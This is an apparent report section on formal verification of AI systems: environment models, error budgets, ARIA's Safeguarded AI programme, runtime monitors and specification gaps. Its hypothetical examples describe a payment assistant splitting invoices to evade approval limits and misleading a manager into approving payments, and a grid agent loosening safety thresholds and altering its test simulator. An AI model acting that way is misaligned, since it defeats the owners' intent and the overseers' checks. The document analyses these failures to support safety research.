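Goal(θ) = R ⇒ in every environment in M, a system with weights θ comes within ε of the best possible total reward under R

Here θ stands for the weights, and ε allows for failures caused by incompetence rather than bad goals. Given such a theorem, a certificate about goals implies a certificate about consequences, although only for the environments in M. Without it, a company could have a certificate about its assistant's goals and still know nothing about what will happen to its money.

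Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively, partly because a goal can always be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. An assistant might aim to pay approved invoices, or only those that a current employee approved, and its past behaviour may fit both. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to discover a system's one true goal. It matters less to a developer who can choose a definition and prove that it has the right implications for behaviour, but nobody has such a definition for trained networks.

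Researchers have recently found information related to goals inside networks. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a marked square on a grid. They then trained probes, small models that extract particular information from a network's activations. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the agent and the marked square. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Arghal and colleagues note, however, that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

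However, the marked square was in the prompt, and a network can represent a place without trying to get there. The agent's behaviour was also hard to summarize as a single goal. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This could be a second goal or a mistake, and the probes do not determine which.

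Explanations of a network's internal workings can be as ambiguous as explanations of its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that incompatible algorithms each fitted the same small trained network perfectly, even by strict causal criteria. Interventions on the activations are not conclusive either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that pushing the activations at one point in a network in a learned direction can change the output even when replacing the entire activation state at that point does not. Such an intervention shows what the network can be made to do, which may not be what it does by itself.

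*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether two networks implement the same algorithm, in an attempt to avoid having to describe that algorithm. This could help a developer who already has a network with the right goal, but someone would first have to establish that it has that goal.

Another approach is to have a language model read the weights directly. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a model predicted how small game-playing networks would act after each of 15 possible histories of an opponent's moves. All 15 predictions were right in 34 of 36 replies. Running each network once on each history would have given the same information, which describes the network's behaviour rather than its goal.

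*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) comes closer to examining goals. It tested whether the language model Claude could identify the task a network was trained on, such as an Atari game, from the weights alone. Claude could recognize familiar controllers and work out which inputs a policy depended on. When asked what data a network had learned from, it relied on its prior expectations. A verifier that did this would be unsound, because it could certify a network for resembling the ones it expected.

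## What the guarantee assumes about the environment

Checking a rule about consequences requires information about how the world responds to the system. Suppose the company with the payment assistant adds a rule that no invoice may cost it more than the invoiced amount. The assistant sends exactly one payment order per invoice. At one bank, each order moves the money once. At another, the computer that receives orders sometimes loses its connection, tries again and pays twice. The assistant's code and outputs are the same at both banks, but it satisfies the rule only at the first. A verifier that examines only the assistant must give the same result for both banks, so a sound verifier cannot certify the assistant for either.

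*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests verifying that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids the need to model the real environment. The payment gate, for example, acts correctly given what the log contains. But the system's knowledge may be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its view, predicts a clear path, and hits the obstacle even though it acted reasonably on what it knew.

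### How the environment enters the proof

The simplest environment model is a list of assumptions. In Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the description of the environment is an explicit premise of the claim, so anyone can read what the proof takes for granted. For the invoice rule, three assumptions are enough:

1. The bank carries out each order at most once.
2. The bank never moves more than the amount on the order.
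3. Only the assistant's orders can take money out of the account.

The assistant sends one order per invoice, for the invoiced amount. The first two assumptions imply that this order costs the company no more than that amount, and the third implies that nothing else costs it anything. The bank might pay twice if the first assumption were false, and a supplier might collect the money again by direct debit if the third were false.

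An engineer can also list everything the bank might do, such as paying today, paying next week or rejecting the order, and have the verifier check the rule in every case. This list is an over-approximation of the environment. Computer scientists call such a model nondeterministic because it includes possible behaviours without their probabilities. This approach is particularly useful for modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest allowing a set of behaviours for each person. The proof about the payment gate did this for everyone who writes to the assistant.

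Some failures are rare but impossible to exclude, and these call for probabilities. The engineer may not know exactly how often the bank duplicates an order, but may be confident that the chance is at most 1 in 10,000 for each order, whatever happened before. The model is then the set of all probability distributions that respect this limit, and the verifier calculates the worst case. For 1,000 orders, the chance of at least one duplicate is at most

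1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Such a set can represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where people can put a probability on each possibility, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can't.

### How much the model should allow

A certificate for a permissive model of the environment is stronger than one for a narrow model. If every environment in M is also in M′, then a proof for M′ is also a proof for M. A model that allowed every environment would therefore give the strongest certificate, but most rules about consequences could not be proved under it, because some environments would break the rule whatever the system did. For example, no one can prove that an account will never be emptied if the model allows the bank to empty it.

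Take two cars that travel at the same speed v, one behind the other. The verifier has to prove that the rear car never hits the front one. The rear car takes a time T to react and then brakes with deceleration b. If the model allows the front car to brake with deceleration up to a, where a is at least b, the rear car needs a gap of

vT + v²/(2b) − v²/(2a)

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and b = 6 m/s², the answer depends heavily on the model:

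| What the model allows | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 15 metres |
| The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 34 metres |
| The front car stops instantly | 90 metres |
| Another car cuts in at any distance | No gap is enough |

A limit of 8 m/s² may be reasonable for brakes, but it doesn't cover a front car that hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. A certified car 34 metres behind would then crash into the front car at about 26 m/s. A gap of 90 metres would prevent this, but on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into it.

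*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists environment modelling first among five challenges for verifying AI. Formal verification has succeeded with systems like device drivers, which have a well-defined interface with their environment. Over-approximating that environment, by allowing more behaviours than can actually occur, usually works. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. If engineers have the list and allow every behaviour, they are likely to get so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. Learning how human drivers behave from data doesn't easily solve the problem, because the model's accuracy depends on the data and on which features of driving the designer chose to include.

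Seshia and colleagues propose starting from the system instead. The engineer, or an algorithm, looks for assumptions about the environment under which the system meets its specification. Ideally these are the weakest such assumptions, but the system must also be able to check them efficiently while it runs, so the engineer may have to use stronger ones. They report that this has worked in simple cases.

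### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by three conditions:

- The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the environment model.
- The environment model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification, and over-approximates them where feasible.

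A more formal version of the definition has four components. The first is a policy π, which gives a probability distribution over the next action for every history of observations and actions. The others are:

- an environment model m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)), which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state
- a specification ψ: Π × M → [0, 1], which gives a number to every combination of a policy and an environment model
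- a verifier V, which computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of possible values

The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. For the payment assistant, ψ(π, m) could be the worst-case probability that the bank duplicates a payment during the next 1,000 orders. The verifier might return the interval from 0 to 0.095, which would satisfy a company that tolerates a 10% risk.

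The formal version leaves out the third condition. It doesn't require m to resemble the world, so a system could satisfy this version relative to a model in which banks never make mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues do say elsewhere that people should be able to audit the model or monitor its relevant parts while the system runs.

They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

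| Level | Environment model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
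| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly filled templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts humans have all audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
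| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | A combination of levels 5 and 6 |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including formal proof |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

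Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker one of its users. The payment gate scores very well on this scale, though partly because its rule is about outputs. Its rule about orders is at level 3, and the proof is short enough to read and holds for any order the language model might produce.

For level 4, "soundly abstract" means much the same as it does in abstract interpretation. The model must allow for everything physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is accurate enough for this, provided the specification also keeps the system within the conditions where the theories are reliable. The computation would be immense. Even perfect physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

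One reason to model the environment separately, instead of trying to understand the AI, is that the world may sometimes be easier to describe than a system that acts skilfully in it. Dalrymple and colleagues draw an analogy to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

#### From code translation to the climate

Their eight examples vary widely in how hard the environment is to model. An AI that translates programs from C to Rust needs an environment model that covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Replacing old software with verified versions requires a reliable account of what the old code was for. The model for a data centre covers shared computers, tenants and secure hardware. A self-driving car needs models of roads, weather, other vehicles and people, and a household robot needs to cope with homes of every layout.

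The remaining three examples depend on science that is far from complete. An AI doctor would need a model of the human body, a system that screens DNA orders would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and a system that stabilises the climate would need a model of how the climate responds to interventions.

Some other applications need less modelling. In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 proposal for provably safe systems starts with simple physical parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, each proved to meet its specification. Engineers would combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. Hardware matters because attackers have exploited its properties to break into formally verified systems. Possible products include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips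 that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple originally directed. ARIA at first divided the work into three areas: a language and platform for environment models, specifications and certificates; machine learning to help experts build models and to train verifiable systems; and real-world applications.

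According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled the main phase of the second area because general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the required abilities. The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for this work has moved to the tools.

The programme originally planned to demonstrate AI systems that worked under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using many AI agents to model and verify critical software and infrastructure.

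ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on the mathematics of a common language for environment models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and certificates. Other teams are working on a platform where many AI agents can build proofs in parallel and every stored theorem is checked, and on ways to help people audit the assumptions. Ammann points out that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

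Its first applications are in cybersecurity. In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use. A firewall avoids most of the difficulty of modelling the environment, because its surroundings can only send it data, and the model can allow for any data. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where over-approximation will be harder to use.

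### The error budget

A very strong proof may contribute little to safety if the environment model is doubtful. Suppose that the probability of failure is at most e when the model is right, and that the model is wrong with probability at most d. Every failure occurs either with a right model or with a wrong one, so:

P(failure) = P(failure and model right) + P(failure and model wrong) ≤ e + d

With e = 10⁻⁹ and d = 10⁻², the total is at most 0.010000001. A proof a thousand times weaker, with e = 10⁻⁶, would raise this bound only to 0.010001, while halving d would roughly halve it. So once e is well below d, the developer should work on the model instead of improving the proof further.

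The proof is still worth having because, without it, the system might fail 30% of the time even if the model is right. But the proof can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion, such as Butler and Finelli considered for a flight system, unless somebody also shows that the model's chance of being wrong is about that small.

This bound may be pessimistic, because it counts every error in the model as a failure of the system. If only one in twenty errors led to a failure, the risk in the example would be about 1 in 2,000. The proof gives no information about this fraction, and an attacker would look for the errors that cause failures.

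The guarantee also weakens the longer the system operates. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system proved safe relative to this model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes a million steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Keeping it at 99% over the same number of steps requires an ε of about one in a hundred million.

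### Estimating the chance that the model is wrong

One way to estimate d is to assign each assumption a probability of failure and add these up. The sum is a valid upper bound even if the failures are related. But the probabilities are often guesses, and the sum omits any assumption nobody thought to write down.

People may be tempted to trust the assumption of isolation too much. Suppose a certificate for an AI agent assumes that the agent can't reach the internet. If an engineer has left a connection open by mistake, the proof doesn't cover anything the agent does through it.

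Another way is to compare the model with records of what happened. If a bank has processed 3,000 orders without a duplicate, the usual calculation supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A rate below one in a billion would take about three billion orders. The company has therefore replaced tests of the assistant with tests of the bank, and needs the same assumption that the future will resemble the past. This is still progress, because the bank's records exist before the assistant does and can support certificates for every later version of it. (The records are less useful if the assistant changes how others behave, for instance by attracting fraudsters.)

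For a learned environment model, "right or wrong" is too crude, since its predictions are always slightly off. A better measure is how far off they are. Suppose that at each step, the model's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most δ. Over n steps, the error in any probability is then at most nδ, so:

P(failure) ≤ e + nδ

With δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 steps, the second term is 1%. Showing that a particular event has a probability below 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 trials in which it never occurs, and a robot may need that many trials for every kind of situation it can enter.

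*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) discusses how to measure such errors. Existing estimates are conservative and often assume that the data keep the same distribution or that the agent has already explored everywhere. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never seen use the same route. The average error measured in the corridor doesn't show how accurate the model is on the shortcut. Delgrange proposes estimating the error separately for different parts of the environment, updating it as the robot learns, and having the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified. This proposal is a research agenda and not yet a working system.

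Choosing actions with the model can also make its errors more dangerous. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes and the model is wrong about ten of them, which it predicts to be fast and safe when they are neither. A randomly chosen route has a 1% chance of being one of the ten, but if those ten have the best predicted times, the planner will pick one of them every time. Good average predictions therefore don't establish safety. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that optimization can favour actions whose results the model overestimates.

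A third approach is to consider many possible models, weight each by how well it fits the data, and calculate the risk across all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues favour this Bayesian method, although exact calculations are usually impractical and developers would have to approximate them. The method works only if at least one of the candidate models is close to the truth. If none of a robot's candidate models includes forklifts, for example, the calculated risk will leave out collisions with them and may be far too low.

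### Mars landers, DNA and missing data

Critics argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, so formal verification would not soon provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. One of their examples was the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a formal verification tool on its software, but the tool only checked for faults in the code and proved nothing about the Martian atmosphere, the parachute or whether a transistor would fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software causes about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, removing every software fault would lower the failure rate from 50% to roughly 40%.

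That is a good argument against treating a proof about software as a proof about a mission. It is weaker as an argument against verifying the software, since a space agency would highly value cutting its failure rate by ten percentage points. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can reply that they, too, only promise safety relative to a model, but then they should be careful with the word "guarantee". In the error budget, e can be a proven bound, but d is usually an estimate, which makes their sum an estimate.

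The critics' second example was DNA synthesis. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating human bodies, each with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, so a certificate that depends on simulations like these won't be available soon.

The reply is that a useful certificate can claim much less. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A verifier could check that such a machine compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and rejects anything too similar. This check requires a model of the machine but not of the human body, because the rule only concerns outputs. However, the rule doesn't cover dangerous sequences that don't resemble any on the list. The same paper also includes the broader kind of guarantee that the critics attacked.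 One of its eight examples is a system that checks whether the risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit for any given sequence.

A more conservative machine would make only sequences that experts have already found harmless. This would deal with unknown pathogens too, without the missing science, as far as the experts' judgement could be trusted. But the machine would also reject many harmless orders, and biologists who want to make something new would find it nearly useless.

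Even a perfect theory needs data about the present state of the world. In 2024, scientists published a 1.4-petabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about a million times as much data. Critics concluded that the starting data for precise models of people will not be available soon.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone can't supply this information, and propose inferring it from observations with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. This is easy for some rules, such as the one about the payment gate, whose proof needed no data about people's brains because it allowed them to write anything. For other rules, caution makes the proof impossible. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, and the model allows users to react to advice in any way, almost no advice can be proved harmless.

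Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This isn't quite convincing, because the AI's own model might be encoded in its weights in a form no verifier can use, and an AI can also cause a disaster that neither it nor anyone else predicted. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets other people examine them.

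Critics also asked how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A buyer might have to inspect every circuit, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Tamper-detecting hardware of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose might eventually help. Ammann lists this among the programme's open challenges.

### Checking the assumptions during operation

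A developer who can't be sure of the environment model in advance can check it while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend looking for signs that the model is inaccurate and disabling the AI if they appear. If switching the AI off would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a simpler backup system should take over and reach a safe state. They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period, which leaves less to prove than a longer one would, and stopping it when the period ends unless a new verification succeeds.

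How much this helps depends on how much harm the first broken assumption does. If the bank pays an invoice twice, a monitor that compares the bank statement with the log can stop the assistant, and the company loses one payment, or a few if the statement arrives late. In the example with the two cars, the radar may detect immediately that the front car has stopped, but if the backup system has the same brakes and reaction time, the car behind will still hit it at 26 metres per second. The backup can prevent the crash only if the main system always keeps a gap of 90 metres, so the main system can't rely on a narrower model to drive closer.

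A monitor can also detect only what its sensors record. If a fraudster forges an approval that looks exactly like a real one, the log, the payment and the bank statement will all match. Somebody would have to ask the finance manager whether the approval was real.

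## What the guarantee is worth if the specification is wrong

A forged approval defeats the payment rule because the environment model was wrong. But even when the model is accurate, the proof is correct and every approval is real, a company can lose money because the formula allows something nobody there would have agreed to.

Let φ stand for the set of runs that satisfy the specification, and W for the set of runs that the company would accept if it thought about them. A certificate establishes that every run the system can produce belongs to φ, but the company cares about W. If φ ⊆ W, the guarantee carries over in full. If some runs are in φ but not in W, the proof gives no reason to expect the system to avoid them, and a better verifier doesn't help. (In the error budget, a wrong specification adds a term that no proof can reduce.)

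*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. (This is a different Agarwal from the one behind the trilemma.) Counting from 0, the number 20 first appears in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 at position 1. A specification that requires only a position containing 20 is too weak, because it also accepts position 3. A specification that does not allow the answer "not found" is too strong, and a correct program will not satisfy it. Restricting the permitted inputs too much, however, weakens the guarantee. If the specification assumes that no number appears twice, a program can receive a certificate that covers none of the lists with repeats.

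### Three ways to obey the payment rule

Suppose an unapproved invoice for 4,000 pounds arrives, and the assistant pays it in four payments of 1,000 pounds. None of them exceeds the limit, so the formula holds at every step and the gate lets all four through. The company wanted a person to review large expenses, but the formula requires approval only for large individual payments.

The company can limit a total instead:

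For every supplier s: G ( T(s) ≤ 1000 )

T(s) is the sum of all payments made to supplier s in the last 30 days without prior approval. This rule implies the old one, because a single unapproved payment of more than 1,000 pounds would push T(s) over the limit. The gate now has to keep a running total for each supplier, which is still easy to verify. But the company also has to define a supplier. If one person owns five firms, the assistant can still pay that person 5,000 pounds in 30 days without approval. And with a 30-day period, one supplier can receive about 12,000 pounds a year without approval. A single limit for all suppliers would avoid the need to define a supplier, but a company with 40 monthly bills of 100 pounds would then have to approve 30 of them.

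The assistant can also get a real approval by misdescribing the payment. It tells the finance manager that the 4,000 pounds are for the usual software renewal, when the invoice is from a new supplier for something nobody ordered. She approves the payment and the log records her approval, so the formula holds.

To prevent this, the company can accept approvals only for requests that ordinary code produced by copying the supplier, account number and amount from the payment order. A verifier can prove that the manager's screen showed the right details, but not that she read them. The assistant could also still email her about a renewal the day before, or send her 300 requests in an afternoon. To forbid deception in general, the company needs a formula for "misleading". One candidate counts a request as misleading if she would have refused it had she known everything the assistant knew. This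 requires a model of how she makes decisions and a way to determine what a language model knows.

Finally, an assistant that never pays anyone obeys the rule. Logicians say the rule then holds vacuously, because it restricts only large payments and there are none.

Adding the two-day deadline for approved payments is not enough to fix the specification, because the assistant can meet every deadline by never asking for approval. The company also has to define "genuine" formally and require the assistant to request approval for every genuine invoice. The deadline needs exceptions too, such as when the account is empty. But an assistant with access to a savings account could then avoid all payments by keeping the current account empty.

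Engineers can catch the simplest cases by using the verifier to search for a run in which an approved large payment goes out. If there is no such run, the specification or the system is useless. They can also break the system on purpose, for example by deleting the approval check, and see whether the proof still succeeds. These tests don't help with words like "misleading" and "genuine". The original formula used only terms that the gate could compute, but the repairs replace them with terms that people have to judge.

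### How much harm a small mistake does

The size of a mistake in the text of a specification is a poor guide to its consequences. If someone types the limit as 1,100 pounds instead of 1,000, each unapproved payment can be at most 100 pounds too large. But if the specification requires *an* approval before the payment, instead of an approval of *that* payment, one approval in January allows the assistant to empty the account in February.

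The harm depends on the worst run that the formula wrongly allows, and on how likely the system is to produce it. An assistant that pays invoices as they arrive will rarely split one. But if its developers trained it to clear invoices quickly, and approvals take a day, splitting invoices improves its score, and the assistant may well learn to do it during training. Fraudsters who write to the assistant are also looking for gaps in the formula.

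A prohibition like the payment rule divides runs into allowed and forbidden ones without ranking the allowed ones. A gap in the prohibition therefore does most harm when something else pushes the system towards it. An objective scores every outcome, and the system searches for the highest score. If the objective scores a bad outcome too highly, the system's own search leads it to that outcome.

### Objectives that leave something out

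Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied objectives that omit some of the things people care about. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes. People's utility increases with each attribute, but resources are limited, so the system eventually has to trade one attribute for another. The designer gives the system a fixed objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes it.

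One of their examples is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

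| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective increases throughout, but utility rises to its maximum of 20 and then falls below its starting level. Anyone who judged the objective by its early results would have thought it was a good one.

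Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum there. Their main theorem shows that this can be arbitrarily bad when, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every attribute can meet this condition. Then, for any incomplete objective and any level of utility, the system ends up below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that the system keeps optimizing the same objective without limit and that the attributes compete for resources.

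A certificate that a system maximizes such an objective would be bad news, because a less competent system might have stopped halfway. But a proved prohibition can limit the damage. Suppose a verifier establishes that the ranking system never lets diversity or well-being fall below 3. Revenue and engagement stop at 6.4 each, and utility ends at 18.8, which is higher than at the start, even though the objective is still incomplete. Such a prohibition works only if someone thought of the omitted attributes and can measure them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure.

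They propose two remedies. The first is for the system to leave unchanged every attribute the objective omits, so that each gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. The second is for people to replace the objective at regular intervals with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while, if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A static proof could establish that the system will accept each new objective, but not that people will choose good ones.

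### Proxies that cannot be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an imperfect objective is completely safe to optimize. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises J₁, the expected total reward under the first, but lowers J₂, the expected total reward under the second. If the first function is a proxy and the second is the true reward, the system can then improve its proxy score while reducing the true reward. If no such change of policy exists, the functions are unhackable.

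Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. But if the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom at 1 each and ignores the kitchen, then whenever it scores one set of rooms above another, the owner values that set at least as much.

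This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another cleans the bedroom and the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. On average, the first policy scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while the second scores 0.9 and is worth 1.8. The proxy that was safe for fixed choices is therefore hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include all the random ones, two reward functions are unhackable (no change of policy raises one while lowering the other) only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them treats all policies as equally good. The result still holds when only policies close to the best proxy score are considered. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. For a finite list of policies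 that don't all behave alike, there is always some informative proxy that differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. A verifier could prove that a system will only follow policies on such a list, but the designer would still have to find such a proxy.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reversal even if it is tiny or the system would never discover it, so a hackable proxy may cause no trouble in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is that of the old robot, which cleaned each room with probability one half, or 1.5 rooms on average.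 A new robot that always cleans the attic and the bedroom cleans two rooms, so it is an improvement even though its proxy ignores the kitchen.

### How much a safe objective has to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information about people's preferences an objective needs before a very capable system can safely maximize it. The paper considers objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. In one example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass.

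The lower bound on the information is D/p. Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most achievable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the value people require and the value they could expect if the system maximized an arbitrary objective. A small p raises the bound because the designer has to identify many safe outcomes in case most of them turn out to be unachievable.

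Suppose people require a value of 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the objective must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a manageable size. Marklund and colleagues estimate millions or billions of terabytes because they assume that describing a single outcome takes terabytes. But D depends on how rare the safe outcomes are, and can be much smaller than the length of a description.

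The bound also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But real preferences are related, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. An extension of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but it still assumes that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a system with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the starting point, even if its objective contains very little information.

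None of these theorems shows that a prohibition like the payment rule is unsafe. But they matter for a certified system if the network behind the gate pursues an objective, because the network will then tend towards the permitted runs that score best, even if the prohibition allows them by mistake.

### Whether there is a fixed target

So far, W has been a definite set that the formula fails to match. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human values in general provide no unique and unchanging target.

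When people disagree, combining their preferences can produce an inconsistent ranking even if each person's own ranking is consistent. Suppose three directors vote on the payment limit. Anna's first choice is 500 pounds, then 1,000, then 5,000. Ben's is 1,000, then 5,000, then 500. Carla's is 5,000, then 500, then 1,000. A majority then prefers 500 to 1,000, 1,000 to 5,000, and 5,000 to 500. Whichever limit the company chooses, two of the three directors would prefer the same alternative. Großmann cites work by Eckersley that uses impossibility results of this kind to argue that no single objective can meet all reasonable demands.

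Even one person's values are hard to specify, because they depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a drug binds to a protein. This seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction.

Values also change, and AI systems may help change them. Großmann calls this performative target shift. After a year of sensible payments, the finance manager may decide that approvals are a waste of time. Perhaps she has learned that the assistant is reliable, or its many requests have worn her down. If the specification requires the assistant to do what she currently wants, the assistant can satisfy it by changing what she wants.

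This argument is strong against a general certificate that a system is aligned with human values, but much weaker against a certificate for the payment rule. Großmann accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. One of Großmann's points even favours formal specifications. If people decide what they intended only after seeing the results, they can call almost any bad result misalignment. They should therefore fix the target in advance, and a formula does this as precisely as anything can.

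### What a proof can establish when people disagree

Developers can limit the specification to rules that nearly everyone accepts. The three directors disagree about the limit, but they would all object to an unapproved payment of 50,000 pounds. A rule that forbids only runs they all reject needs neither a vote nor a complete theory of their values. A static proof can cover such a rule in full, but it doesn't cover anything the rule leaves out. People also have to still agree on the rule once it is written as a formula. Everyone agrees that an assistant should do no harm, but only because each person can decide separately what counts as harm.

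Another reply is to ask for a fair procedure instead of the correct values. In Großmann's summary, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process. Großmann objects that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. It does, but that problem may be easier, since people often obey laws they voted against. A verifier could prove that the system follows the adopted principles, once someone has formalized them, and that nobody can change them without the required votes. Whether the process was fair would remain a political question.

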